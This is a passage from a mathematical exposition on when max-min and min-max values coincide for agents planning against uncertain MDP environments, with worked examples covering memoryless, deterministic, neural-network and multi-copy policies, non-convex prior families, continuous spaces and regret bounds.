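A class of policies is closed under mixing if, for every lottery over its members, some member does at least as well in every environment. This is Fan's condition on the agent's side. History-dependent stochastic policies satisfy it by Kuhn's theorem. Memoryless stochastic policies do not, because the fair toss between "always A" and "always B" has utility 2 in both environments and no memoryless policy achieves that. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, trace this failure to randomness that the agent cannot carry from one step to the next.

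With finitely many environments and bounded utilities, the size of the gap has a simple meaning for any class of policies.

1. Against a fixed prior, the utility of a lottery is an average of its members' utilities, so the lottery cannot beat its best member. Allowing lotteries therefore leaves the min-max value unchanged.
2. Once the agent may use lotteries over the class, Wald's version of the minimax theorem applies, and the max-min value rises to meet the min-max value.
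3. The gap without lotteries is therefore exactly what a lottery would add to the agent's guarantee.

In the example, a lottery improves the guarantee by 1 for the deterministic agent and by 0.25 for the memoryless one. A class that is not closed under mixing can still have a gap of zero if one of its members guarantees as much as the best lottery. The slot machine with 21 arms had a gap of zero because arm 10 alone was a minimax choice.

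Besides opening a gap, a restriction can lower the min-max value, since a smaller class may also lack good responses to a known prior. Suppose the wrong action in the example sends the agent to a state that gives no reward for one step and then returns it to s, and let the agent run for four steps. An agent with memory can try one action and switch if it fails, which earns 4 or 3. If it tosses a coin to choose the first action, it guarantees an average of 3.5. A memoryless agent that always plays A earns 4 or 2, and no memoryless policy averages more than 3 under the even prior. The min-max value therefore falls from 3.5 to 3, because the agent cannot learn from its mistake. The most a memoryless agent can guarantee is 2.875, with p = 1/2. The gap is only the remaining 0.125, and it would close if the agent could toss a coin once and remember the result.

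### How much a deterministic agent can lose

Buening and colleagues leave open whether the game has a value when the agent may use only deterministic policies, and conjecture that it generally does not. They reason that a finite problem has finitely many such policies, so it is unlikely that one of them is a max-min policy. A finite set always contains a policy that is best within the set, but that policy is unlikely to guarantee as much as the best lottery. With only deterministic policies, the equality fails in the two-environment example but holds in the slot machine example.

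The loss is limited when measured by regret. Suppose a lottery has regret at most r in each of n environments.

1. Its regrets over the n environments add up to at most nr.
2. This total is an average of the totals for the deterministic policies in the lottery, so at least one of them has a total of at most nr.
3. Regret is never negative, so that policy's regret is at most nr in each environment.

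A deterministic agent's smallest guaranteed regret is therefore at most n times that of an agent that may randomise. The two-environment example reaches this limit, because the coin toss has a regret of 1 in each environment, while each deterministic policy has a regret of 2 in one of them.

The same reasoning applies to the probability of failing at a task, and explains a result in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025). Their agent runs forever and succeeds if the states it keeps revisiting satisfy a given condition. They show that if the agent can get its probability of success arbitrarily close to 1 in every environment, it can do so without randomising. If a lottery fails with probability at most ε in each of n environments, one of its deterministic policies fails with probability at most nε in each, which shrinks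 to zero as ε does. When the best guarantee is below 1, the agent may need to randomise.

They illustrate success with a deck that has one card missing. The agent may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it likes before naming the missing card. If it waits until it has seen 51 different cards, it succeeds with probability 1 without needing to randomise. If it had to guess at once, any fixed guess would fail in 51 of the 52 possible environments, while a uniformly random guess would succeed with probability 1/52, the min-max value, in all of them.

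### Planning for several MDPs at once

Finding one policy for a finite set of MDPs is studied under the names "multi-model" and "multiple-environment" MDPs. Much of this work concerns how hard it is to compute what the agent can guarantee, which is a separate question from whether the order of moves matters.

Even two environments can make the computation hard. In *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, Raskin and Sankur (2014) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether an agent has a strategy that reaches a target with at least a given probability in each of two environments. This means that no efficient general method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Their proof encodes the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list have a given product. In the cases they construct, a randomised strategy meets the requirement only if a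 deterministic one does, so randomising would not remove the difficulty of finding the right plan.

Androulakis reached a similar conclusion for agents that run forever with discounted rewards. He considers a cutting-plane search whose last step decides whether some mixed policy reaches a target value in every MDP, and identifies this step with a problem about "blind" policies that Vlassis and colleagues had shown to be NP-hard. Given a short list of candidate policies, a linear program quickly finds the weights of the mixture, so choosing the weights cannot be the hard part by itself.

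For a fixed finite horizon, Bovy and colleagues compare the difficulty of planning with and without memory. According to earlier work they cite, the problem is PSPACE-complete when the agent may use its whole history, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly a very long time. Bovy and colleagues prove that if the agent may use only the current state and the time step, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The complexity class of such problems, written ∃ℝ, lies between NP and PSPACE. The polynomials are of the same kind as 1 + p₁ + p₁p₂ in the two-environment example.

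When planning in a single environment, even one whose state the agent cannot fully observe, some deterministic policy is always best among those that use only the latest observation and the time, so a computer can guess a policy and check it. With several environments, the agent generally needs randomness and has to choose the probabilities for different steps separately. The hardness proof treats each time step as a separate player on a team. It starts from games in which two players who cannot coordinate their random choices face a common opponent, a problem already known to be ∃ℝ-hard. For MDPs, Bovy and colleagues add environments that relabel the states so that the second player cannot infer the first player's action from the state.

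They also show how much memory removes this difficulty for a blind agent, which observes nothing and so can only follow a sequence of actions. With n environments, some lottery over at most n sequences is optimal. An agent with n memory states can draw one of these sequences at the start and remember which one it drew. The problem is then NP-complete. It is in NP because an algorithm can guess n sequences and find their weights with a linear program. If the agent is only guaranteed to have some fixed fraction (below 1) of n memory states, the problem is ∃ℝ-complete. In the two-environment example, two memory states, one for "always A" and one for "always B", raise the guarantee from 1.75 to 2. An agent that does make observations may need more than n memory states, because it may also have to remember what it has seen.

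### Policies that a neural network represents

A neural-network policy computes a score for each action from the agent's history or a summary of it. The softmax function then gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to its score. With two actions, A has probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is A's score minus the other action's score.

Suppose the network chooses only the first action in the example, and the agent then repeats whatever worked. The agent's utility in μ1 is 1 + 2/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is convex for negative θ and concave for positive θ. Utility was linear in the probability q, but over all θ it is neither convex nor concave.

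This loss of concavity leaves the gap at zero. The max-min and min-max values depend on which combinations of utilities the agent can reach, and reparameterising the policies does not change those combinations. As θ runs over the real numbers, q takes every value strictly between 0 and 1. "Always A" is now a limit that no finite θ reaches, so some priors have no exact best response. But the agent still guarantees 2 at θ = 0, and Nature can still hold it to 2 with the even prior, so both values are 2.

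Buening and colleagues train the policy by gradient descent-ascent, which alternates small improvements to the policy with small changes to the prior that make it worse for the agent. They show that, for a finite set of MDPs and a policy with a separate softmax for each history, this method finds an approximately stationary point, where small changes to the policy would barely reduce its worst-case regret. Their bound on the number of iterations grows at least as fast as the tenth power of the horizon.

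A stationary point can be far from a minimax policy. At θ = 6 in the example, the agent almost always starts with A. Its largest regret is 1.995, close to the maximum of 2, but the slope of this regret in θ is only about 0.005. The minimax policy, at θ = 0, has a regret of 1.

Networks can also create real gaps, because they share weights across histories and so may not be able to represent every policy. At one extreme, a network that ignores the history and uses the same θ at every step is the memoryless agent, which has a gap of 0.25.

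A single memory input can narrow this gap. Let x be 0 at the start, 1 after A has worked and −1 after B has worked, and let the network use θ = b + wx. With b = 0, the agent's first action is a fair coin toss, and it repeats a successful action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Its guarantee approaches 2 as w grows. If the designer caps w at 2, the guarantee is about 1.94. The min-max value remains 2 as long as b can be arbitrarily large, because the network can then come arbitrarily close to "always A" or "always B".

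A lottery over networks restores the equality for any architecture if there are finitely many environments and utilities are bounded. The agent draws a complete set of weights before the run and keeps it until the end. Its expected utility is then linear in the lottery, even if that utility depends irregularly on the weights. With n environments, a lottery over at most n networks comes as close as desired to the best guarantee. A single network can do the same if it receives a random number at the start, can consult that number at every step, and is flexible enough to follow a different policy for each number.

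The algorithm of Buening and colleagues returns one policy, drawn at random from those produced during training. If a designer draws once and deploys the same network in every run, the agent is committed to a single policy, and Nature can choose a prior that exploits its weaknesses. Drawing again before each run would make the agent's strategy a lottery over policies, but their stationarity result does not establish that this lottery is minimax.

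### Several copies of one policy

In ad hoc teamwork, an agent has to cooperate with partners it has not met. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) treats the choice of partners as the unknown environment. In each game, c of the m players run the agent's policy, and the other m − c follow fixed policies from a finite population. A scenario k specifies c and the fixed partners, and the agent's utility is the average total reward of its c copies. Nature chooses a probability distribution β over scenarios.

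Their Corollary 4.1 states that this game has a value if the states, actions, horizon and population are finite and the agent knows the reward function. Its proof follows the one for finite MDPs. If φ is the agent's lottery over deterministic policies d, the proof writes the utility as

Σ_d Σ_k φ(d) β(k) U(d, k),

which is linear in φ and in β.

The argument works for c = 1. The partners' policies are fixed, so each scenario becomes a one-player problem in which the agent might not see the whole state. The agent still remembers its own observations and actions, so Kuhn's theorem applies, and the rest of the finite proof carries over.

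With two copies that randomise independently, the formula changes. The copies may draw different deterministic policies d and d′, so the utility in scenario k is

Σ_d Σ_d′ φ(d) φ(d′) U(d, d′, k).

This is quadratic in φ, and with c copies it is a polynomial of degree c. The formula in the proof applies when all copies use the same random draw. The memoryless agent had the same difficulty, because its successive steps had to agree without a shared random draw.

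A small game shows that the equality can then fail. Two copies and one fixed partner each choose A or B once, and each player receives 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. The partner always plays A in one scenario and always plays B in the other. If each copy plays A with probability p, the utilities are p² in the first scenario and (1 − p)² in the second.

If the agent commits first, its best choice is p = 1/2, which guarantees 1/4. If Nature commits first and gives the A-partner probability β, the utility βp² + (1 − β)(1 − p)² is convex in p, so the agent's best response is p = 0 or p = 1, with utility max(β, 1 − β). The lowest Nature can make this is 1/2, which leaves a gap of 1/4. If both copies could see the same coin toss, the utilities would be p and 1 − p, and the max-min and min-max values would both be 1/2. With c independent copies and one such partner, the agent's guarantee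 falls to 1/2^c, while the min-max value stays at 1/2.

In this check, Nature can choose only scenarios with c = 2, but the corollary covers every c from 1 to m. With the full set, Nature could place a single copy between an A-partner and a B-partner, who never match, and both values would be 0. A different two-player game has a gap even with the full set. Its only possible partner plays A or B with equal probability. Each player receives 0 if both play A and 1 if both play B. If their choices differ, the player who chose A receives 2 and the other loses 2.

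A single copy that plays A with probability p has an expected reward of (3p − 1)/2 with this partner. Two independent copies average (1 − p)², because the rewards of 2 and −2 cancel. The minimum of the two is largest at p = 1/2, where both equal 1/4. If Nature commits first, it does best by giving the one-copy scenario probability 2/5. "Always A" and "always B" then both have utility 2/5, and no p between 0 and 1 does better. The max-min value is therefore 1/4, and the min-max value is 2/5.

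Villin and colleagues also state that the corresponding regret game has a value. But in the three-player matching game with the full set of scenarios, the smallest regret the agent can guarantee is 3/4, while Nature can force only 1/2 if it commits first.

The results that do not depend on the order of moves still hold. For any fixed policy, however many copies run it, the worst prior puts all its probability on one scenario, because utility remains linear in the prior. The max-min policy therefore still has the best worst case over the training scenarios. However, it may not be a best response to a worst-case prior. For example, in the three-player matching game with c = 2, the policy p = 1/2 has utility 1/4 under the even prior, while "always A" has utility 1/2.

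In their discussion of computation, Villin and colleagues acknowledge that with more than one copy "the game is no longer single-agent", and that the convergence result of Buening and colleagues applies only when every scenario has a single learner. During training, they therefore let the other c − 1 copies run an earlier version of the policy, which the learner treats as a fixed partner, so that each update resembles a one-player problem. But at deployment all c copies run the final policy, so the policy's utility is again a polynomial in φ unless the copies share their random choices.

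## Infinitely many environments and restricted families of priors

An agent that knows nothing about a transition probability cannot narrow it to a short list of candidates, so Bayesian agents often use a Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior over probability vectors that reduces to the Beta distribution when there are two outcomes. A Dirichlet-product prior draws the transition probabilities for each state-action pair independently from a separate Dirichlet distribution. Buening and colleagues assume a finite set M in their theorem and leave open whether the utility and regret games have a value when priors are restricted to a family like this one.

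If the states, actions and horizon are finite, an infinite set of environments M does not break the max-min equality. But the equality can fail for regret if the family of priors B contains only products of Dirichlet distributions, because these products do not form a convex set.

### A continuum of environments

Suppose that in the two-environment example action A keeps the agent in s with probability θ and action B does so with probability 1 − θ, where θ can be any number from 0 to 1. The original μ1 and μ2 are the cases θ = 1 and θ = 0. Surviving one step no longer reveals the environment, so the agent has four deterministic plans to consider:

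| Plan while in s | Utility |
|---|---|
| A, then A | 1 + θ + θ² |
| A, then B | 1 + 2θ − θ² |
| B, then B | 3 − 3θ + θ² |
| B, then A | 2 − θ² |

Nature can choose any distribution over θ, but the expected utilities depend only on the means of θ and θ². More generally, over T steps, the utility of a deterministic policy is a polynomial of degree at most T − 1 in the transition probabilities, so its expected value depends on the prior only through the means of finitely many products of those probabilities.

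As noted for finite MDPs, Kneser's theorem gives the equality in general, because the lotteries over finitely many deterministic policies form a compact convex set. Utility is continuous in the lottery and linear in both the lottery and the prior, so with bounded rewards the only remaining condition is that B is convex. B need not be closed or compact, and utility need not vary continuously from one environment to the next. After Kuhn's theorem has turned the lotteries into stochastic policies, the result is

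max_π inf_β U(π, β) = inf_β max_π U(π, β)

for any set of environments and any convex B. The same argument applies to Bayesian regret.

In the example, the value for utility is 1.75. If θ is certain to be 1/2, every plan has utility 1.75. A fair coin toss between "always A" and "always B" has utility 2 − θ + θ², which is never below 1.75. If M leaves out θ = 1/2, Nature can get arbitrarily close to 1.75 without reaching it, so the formula needs an infimum rather than a minimum.

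The value for regret is still 1. The coin toss has regret 2·max(θ, 1 − θ) − 1, which is at most 1, and Nature can force a regret of 1 by giving θ = 0 and θ = 1 equal probability. The extra environments help Nature when it minimises utility but not when it maximises regret.

### Replacing the continuum by a grid

A finite grid offers a second route to the equality when Nature may use any prior over M. Suppose M contains a finite set G such that every environment in M has a neighbour in G where each policy's utility differs by at most ε. Write "max-min over G" for the value when Nature can use only the environments in G. Then

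max-min over M ≥ max-min over G − ε = min-max over G − ε ≥ min-max over M − ε.

The first inequality holds because a policy's worst case over M is at most ε below its worst case over G. The equality is Buening and colleagues' theorem for finite sets. The last step holds because Nature can use every prior on G in the larger game too. The gap over M is therefore at most ε, and it is zero if finer grids can make ε arbitrarily small. The Sion–Wolfe game has a gap even though every grid version has a value. The argument does not apply to it because its payoff is discontinuous, so no grid can approximate every choice to within a small error.

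When θ lies on the grid 0, 1/n, …, 1, the value for utility in the example is 1.75 for even n and 1.75 + 1/(4n²) for odd n. Setting n = 1 gives the original game, which has value 2.

Androulakis and Dimitrakakis suggest such a grid for agents that discount the future, weighting a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1. They bound the error by ε/(1 − γ)² when an MDP's transition matrix and mean rewards are ε-close to those of a grid point. For γ = 0.9, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 through this bound requires ε ≤ 0.0001.

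Guggenberger and Huang (2025), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, prove a similar convergence result for regret in treatment choice. A policymaker sees how often each treatment succeeded in a sample and then picks a treatment. There are finitely many deterministic rules, but Nature can choose any success probabilities. The paper restricts those probabilities to a grid and solves the resulting game approximately by fictitious play. The algorithm computes the policymaker's best response using Bayes' rule, so it never has to list the deterministic rules. It returns the average of these responses, as Robinson's convergence theorem requires.

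With two treatments and 300 observations of each, the policymaker can randomise over about 10^13,637 deterministic rules, even after Guggenberger and Huang use symmetry to shorten the list. In 51 minutes their algorithm found a mixture with a reported maximum regret of 0.006939. The exact minimax regret is 0.006940. (No rule can beat the exact value, so the difference in the last digit must come from rounding or the grid.)

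The obstacle is the size of Nature's grid, which grows exponentially with the number of unknown probabilities. An MDP with five states and two actions has ten rows of transition probabilities. If every probability is a multiple of 0.1, each row has 1,001 possible values, so the grid contains about 10³⁰ environments.

### Runs without a fixed end

Discounting also extends the equality to agents that run for ever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after the first T steps adds at most γ^T/(1 − γ) to the agent's utility. For γ = 0.9 and T = 100, this is about 0.00027. Let U_T be the utility from the first T steps. Dropping the later rewards can only lower utility, and the game for U_T has a value, so

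sup_π inf_β U ≥ max_π inf_β U_T = inf_β max_π U_T ≥ inf_β sup_π U − γ^T/(1 − γ).

The gap is at most γ^T/(1 − γ) for every T, so it is zero. The same argument works for regret, because the oracle's utility changes by at most the same amount as the agent's.

In the original two-environment example with γ = 0.9, repeating the safe action for ever is worth 10 and starting with the wrong action is worth 1. The value is 5.5. Stopping after 100 steps lowers the value to 5.49987.

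*Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2019) allows any infinite run in which the largest possible costs at successive steps have a finite sum. Discounted rewards meet this condition, but the long-run average reward per step does not. No finite number of steps affects that average, so truncating the run does not help.

If M is finite, the equality still holds for average reward. This is because each policy has a bounded long-run average in each environment (or a lower limit, if the average does not converge), and Wald's version of the minimax theorem allows lotteries over any set of policies.

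With infinitely many environments, the equality can fail even if there are only three states and two actions. Suppose the agent starts in state u, which gives no reward. If it waits, it moves with probability p to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. If it leaves, it moves to a state that gives a reward of 1/2 per step forever. M contains the environment with p = 0 and those with p = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. An oracle leaves if p = 0 and otherwise waits.

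If Nature commits to a prior first, the agent can wait n steps and then leave. When p = 0, this causes no regret, because a finite delay does not change the long-run average. When p is positive, the regret is (1 − p)ⁿ/2, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The agent can therefore bring its Bayesian regret arbitrarily close to zero under any fixed prior.

Suppose the agent commits first, and let w be the probability that it would wait for ever if it never left u by chance. Its regret is w/2 when p = 0 and approaches (1 − w)/2 as p becomes small. One of these values is at least 1/4, so its worst-case regret is at least 1/4. The agent can guarantee regret of at most 1/4 by tossing a fair coin to choose between waiting for ever and leaving at once, so the gap is 1/4.

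Semicontinuity fails here. The policies "leave after n steps" approach "wait for ever" as n grows, but at p = 0 each of them has zero regret, while "wait for ever" has regret 1/2.

### Families of priors that are not convex

Now let B be any set of priors, and let conv B be its convex hull, the set of all finite mixtures of priors in B. Once the agent has committed, mixing gives Nature nothing, because utility is linear in the prior. The hull is convex, so the equality holds for it whenever one of the earlier arguments applies. Together these facts give

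max_π inf_{β in B} U(π, β) = inf_{β in conv B} U*(β) ≤ inf_{β in B} U*(β).

The gap equals what Nature would gain by secretly randomising over its permitted priors. Similarly, in the earlier result for restricted policies, the gap was the amount a lottery would add to the agent's guarantee.

In the original two-environment example, let B contain only β = 0.2 and β = 0.8. The policy q has utility 2.6 − 1.2q against the first prior and 1.4 + 1.2q against the second, so the agent can guarantee 2.0 with q = 1/2. If Nature commits first, the agent plays a best response to whichever prior it sees and gets 2.6. The convex hull of B contains every prior between 0.2 and 0.8, including β = 0.5, against which the agent can get at most 2.0. Adding β = 0.5 to B makes the two values equal, although B is still not convex.

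There are also natural convex families. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis consider all priors under which some statistic of the environment has a prescribed average, such as its average in past data. Mixing two of these priors leaves the average unchanged, so the family is convex. They add that a policy is robust against such a family if its loss is a linear function of the statistic. Linearity makes the expected loss the same for every prior in the family. But the policy must also be a best response to one of these priors, because a uniformly bad policy can have constant expected loss too.

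Bäuerle and Rieder use a convex family around a reference prior, in which Nature may multiply the probability of any set of environments by at most a fixed factor. In their example, a statistician must decide whether a process succeeds with probability 1/3 or 2/3. Each observation costs 1 and a wrong decision costs 10. Suppose the reference prior gives the first hypothesis probability 0.1.

If the factor is 2, Nature's worst choice is to raise this probability to 0.2. The statistician's best response is to choose the second hypothesis at once, at an expected cost of 2. If the factor is 5, Nature can raise the probability to 0.5, and the best plan is to make one observation and follow it. This plan costs 1 + 10/3, or about 4.33, under both hypotheses, so the statistician can guarantee that cost without randomising.

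### Beta and Dirichlet products

Beta distributions do not form a convex family. If one has its peak near 0.1 and another near 0.9, their even mixture has two peaks inside the interval, which no Beta distribution has.

This creates no gap in the example where A and B keep the agent in s with probabilities θ and 1 − θ, because the family approaches a worst prior in both the utility game and the regret game. A Beta prior with two large, equal parameters concentrates near θ = 1/2, which brings the agent's best utility close to 1.75. A Beta prior with two tiny, equal parameters puts nearly half the probability close to 0 and nearly half close to 1, which brings the lowest Bayesian regret close to 1.

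The result changes if the two actions have separate unknown probabilities. Let A keep the agent in s with probability a, and let B do so with probability b. The pair (a, b) = (1, 0) gives the earlier μ1, and (0, 1) gives μ2. An even lottery between these two pairs forces a regret of 1, but it makes a and b dependent, because one action is safe exactly when the other is not. Under a product prior, a and b are independent, so no product prior can represent this lottery.

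An agent that commits first gains nothing from this restriction. Beta products can concentrate arbitrarily tightly around any pair, so Nature can still choose one that concentrates on the policy's worst environment. The best regret the agent can guarantee is 1, which it achieves by tossing a fair coin to choose between "always A" and "always B". Independence does limit Nature if Nature commits first.

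1. Write g(x) = x + x². Repeating A is worth 1 + g(a), and repeating B is worth 1 + g(b). The oracle repeats whichever action is safer.
2. By repeating the action that is better on average, the agent keeps its Bayesian regret to at most the mean of max(g(a), g(b)) minus the larger of the means of g(a) and g(b).
3. For given means of g(a) and g(b), this difference is largest when a and b take only the values 0 and 1, because the maximum of two numbers is convex in each of them.
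4. If a = 1 with probability p and b = 1 with a probability r no greater than p, the difference is 2(p + r − pr) − 2p = 2r(1 − p). Its maximum is 1/2, at p = r = 1/2.

Beta products with tiny, equal parameters approach this maximum, and switching actions after a success does not help the agent under these priors. The lowest Bayesian regret that Nature can force is therefore 1/2 in the limit, while the minimax regret is 1. Under the independent prior, the agent's choice makes no difference half the time, because both actions are safe or both are unsafe.

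This calculation treated the absorbing state as known. If the run lasts only two steps, transitions out of the second state don't matter, so the same calculation covers the full family of Dirichlet products over two-state MDPs. Nature can force a regret of at most 1/4 if it commits first, while the lowest regret the agent can guarantee is 1/2. The regret game over Dirichlet products therefore has no value in general, even with two states, two actions and two steps.

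For utility, the answer is different if M contains every MDP with the given finite state and action sets and known rewards. Nature can make every action lead to the state whose best immediate reward is lowest. The agent can take the highest immediate reward in every state, which guarantees it the highest utility achievable in Nature's environment. Dirichlet products approach that environment in the limit, so the utility game has a value. But uninformative worst cases like this one led Buening and colleagues to use regret.

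Even with a perfect search and perfect agent responses, a search for the worst prior among Dirichlet products may therefore stop at a Bayesian regret well below the minimax regret. Allowing mixtures of Dirichlet products would close this gap, because such mixtures can approximate any prior over these environments.

### Continuous states and actions

If states or actions vary continuously, the agent has infinitely many deterministic policies, and the lotteries over them may no longer form a compact set. Bongole and colleagues require compactness on Nature's side instead. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the parameter θ identifying the environment ranges over a compact metric space, and that regret is bounded and, for each policy, continuous in θ. If the agent may use lotteries over policies, the minimax regret then equals the largest Bayesian regret that Nature can force by committing first.

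The proof checks the conditions of a minimax theorem from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*.

1. The priors over θ form a convex set and, as in Glicksberg's theorem, a compact one.
2. For a fixed policy, the regret is continuous in θ, so the Bayesian regret varies continuously with the prior.
3. Because the regret is bounded, this continuity carries over from single policies to lotteries.
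4. The Bayesian regret is linear in the lottery and in the prior, which gives the equality.

Nothing here limits the number of states, actions or policies. A worst prior exists, but the agent may only be able to approach its best guarantee.

The continuity condition is strict because it applies to every available policy, even bad ones. Suppose the first state is θ, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent gets 1 for action A and 0 for action B. The policy "play A if the state is at least 1/2, otherwise play B" has regret 1 when θ is just below 1/2 and regret 0 when θ is 1/2. The theorem therefore does not apply to a set of policies that includes this one, even though the game has a value, since "always A" has zero regret for every θ.

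Adding noise to the state removes the jump. If the state is uniformly distributed within 0.1 of θ, the threshold policy's chance of playing A rises steadily from 0 at θ = 0.4 to 1 at θ = 0.6. A small change in θ then barely changes the distribution of what the agent sees, so every policy's regret is continuous in θ. Alternatively, one can exclude threshold policies and apply the theorem to a smaller class of policies.

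Some continuity condition is necessary, however. The Sion–Wolfe game becomes a one-step decision problem if the agent's action is x, the unknown parameter is y and the reward is the game's payoff. An oracle that knows y can always get 1, so the regret is 1 minus the payoff. The equality fails even though the parameter space is compact and the regret is bounded. Nature can force an expected regret of at most 4/7 by committing to a prior first, but the agent cannot guarantee less than 2/3.

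Bäuerle and Rieder impose compactness on the agent's set of actions in each state and need no continuity in the parameter. They assume that costs are bounded and that the next state has a probability density relative to a single distribution that is the same for every environment and action. Both this density and the cost must be lower semicontinuous in the action. The policies then form a compact set in a suitable sense, and the expected cost is lower semicontinuous in the policy, so the Kneser–Fan theorem gives the equality for any set of environments.

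Their Theorem 3.4 penalizes Nature for moving away from a reference prior. The penalty does not depend on the policy, so the same proof works without the penalty for any convex B.

The two theorems cover different problems. If the environment's behaviour changes abruptly at some value of θ, Bäuerle and Rieder's conditions can hold while those of Bongole and colleagues fail. Conversely, if a robot's next position is exactly its old position plus a continuously adjustable command, its transitions have no density of the kind Bäuerle and Rieder require, but its regret may still be continuous in θ.

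*Minimax Regret for Sobolev Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assumes bounded transition densities, but uses them to find how fast minimax regret grows. After the first step, the probability that any policy visits a region of states is at most proportional to the region's size, so errors confined to a small region add little regret. The growth exponent is the larger of two expressions, one for finding good actions in a single state and one for learning them across many states. If ν measures the smoothness of the problem and the actions have d dimensions, the first is (ν + d)/(2ν + d). The second, which also depends on the dimension of the states, is larger when d < 2ν.

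### Regret bounds from the equality

Bongole and colleagues use their theorem to turn bounds on Bayesian regret into bounds on minimax regret, as Lattimore and Szepesvári did for partial monitoring. Bongole and colleagues get their bounds from Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment from its current beliefs and acts as if that environment were true.

In general, their bound adds up, over the steps, how far the states and outcomes under optimal play differ from those that Thompson sampling produces. For a bandit with finitely many environments, k actions, T rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, it simplifies to

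√(½ k H T),

where H is the entropy of the optimal action under the prior. Since H is at most log k, the minimax regret is at most √(½ k T log k). With ten actions and 1,000 rounds, this is about 107. Lattimore and Szepesvári's bound of √(2kT) gives 141 but also covers rewards that an adversary fixes in advance, and it becomes the smaller of the two from 55 actions upwards.

The bandit bound does not depend on the number of environments. For contextual bandits, where a new situation arises each round regardless of past actions, the bound is √(½ k T log N) with N environments, so it gives no finite limit when N is infinite. In linear bandits, the expected reward is the inner product of the action and an unknown vector. If both lie in the d-dimensional unit ball, the minimax regret is at most of order d√(T log T). This bound assumes the continuity condition. Gaussian noise in the rewards would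 ensure it, but without noise a policy could switch actions when the first reward crosses a threshold, and its regret could be discontinuous.

A bound on Bayesian regret is useful here only if it holds for correlated priors, because the worst prior may link the actions, as in the example with a and b. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) proves such a bound for Thompson sampling in its original form. With S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps each, the bound is of order √(SAH³K), up to logarithmic factors and lower-order terms, and it holds under any joint prior over rewards and transitions.

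If rewards can take only finitely many values, the agent has finitely many histories, so the equality for infinite M applies. Some single policy then achieves this rate in every environment, but it does not follow that Thompson sampling with one particular prior does.

### Convex sets in place of single distributions

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) use models of the environment that each assign to every action a closed convex set of distributions over outcomes. Nature may choose a different distribution from the set each round, based on the whole history. For example, a robot could model its own movements with fixed probabilities and the people around it with a set of distributions.

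Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the best reward that the true model guarantees, which is the maximum over actions of the lowest expected reward in that action's set. The order of moves within a round does not affect this benchmark, because Nature chooses separately for each action. It can give every action its lowest expected reward at once, so the agent gains nothing by seeing Nature's choices first. They avoid the more usual benchmark, the best action in hindsight, because earlier work showed that regret against it must grow exponentially with the horizon for some robust MDPs.

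The agent does not know which model is true, and the class of possible models may be infinite. Appel and Kosoy again use a finite grid, whose size depends on how many models it takes to come within ε of every model in the class. They then enlarge each grid model's sets of distributions to include all distributions within ε. If the true model is not on the grid, a nearby grid model with enlarged sets still describes the environment correctly, but less precisely.

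For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, the paper gives a regret bound of order √(H²S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, under a condition that limits the total reward in an episode. An earlier bound did not need that condition, but it grew with T^(2/3) instead of √T. The paper's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and the paper leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T growth.

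## Non-convex problems in which the equality is still proved

In the two-environment example, a memoryless agent's utility curves upwards in its action probability, which caused a gap of 0.25. Similar curvature is common in MDPs, because the probability of a run contains a product of action probabilities. Memoryless policies or single neural networks still reach the equality, or come close to it, in several families of problems, each with some other property that takes the place of concavity.

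### Unknown rewards and known transitions

Suppose the agent knows how its actions move it between states, and Nature chooses only the rewards. If the agent does not use the rewards it receives as evidence, its utility depends only on how often it takes each action in each state. Let d_t(x, a) be the probability that the agent is in state x at step t and takes action a there. These probabilities make up the policy's occupancy measure. Under a reward function r, the utility is

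U(d, r) = Σ_t Σ_x Σ_a d_t(x, a) r(x, a),

which is linear in d and linear in r.

Let ρ(x) be the probability of starting in state x, and let P give the transition probabilities. An occupancy measure has no negative entries and satisfies

Σ_a d₁(x, a) = ρ(x),

Σ_a d_{t+1}(x′, a) = Σ_x Σ_a P(x′ | x, a) d_t(x, a).

These are finitely many linear conditions on a bounded set of numbers, so the solutions form a convex polytope. Every solution also belongs to some policy, which takes action a in state x at step t with probability

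π_t(a | x) = d_t(x, a) / Σ_a′ d_t(x, a′)

wherever the denominator is positive. This policy needs to know only the current state and the step number. An agent that wants the average of two occupancy measures can therefore compute the average and read off a single policy, without tossing a coin at the start and remembering the result.

The polytope is compact, so Kneser's theorem gives the equality for any convex set of bounded reward functions. Nature does not need a prior over these functions, because for this agent a prior has the same effect as the average reward function under it. If the agent discounts the future and runs forever, the discounted sum of the visit probabilities replaces d_t, and the policy no longer has to depend on the step number.

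For example, let A always keep the agent in s and let B always move it to the absorbing state. In one environment the agent gets reward 1 per step in s and 0 in the absorbing state, and in the other the rewards are swapped. If n is the expected number of steps in s, the two utilities are n and 3 − n. A memoryless agent that chooses A with probability p has n = 1 + p + p², the same polynomial as before, and can reach any n between 1 and 3. With p ≈ 0.366, n is 1.5 and the agent gets 1.5 in both environments. Under the even prior every memoryless policy has expected utility 1.5, so none can guarantee more and the gap is zero.

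An agent that sees its first reward before acting can do better here. It learns which state gives reward and collects 3 in the first environment and 2 in the second, so both values rise to 2. The linear formula does not apply to this agent because its visit frequencies depend on the reward function, but the proof for finite MDPs still covers it if the history includes the rewards.

### What goes wrong when the transitions differ

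If environments have different transition probabilities, the same policy has a different occupancy measure in each. The possible occupancy measures in each environment form a convex polytope, but a memoryless agent cannot choose a point in each polytope independently.

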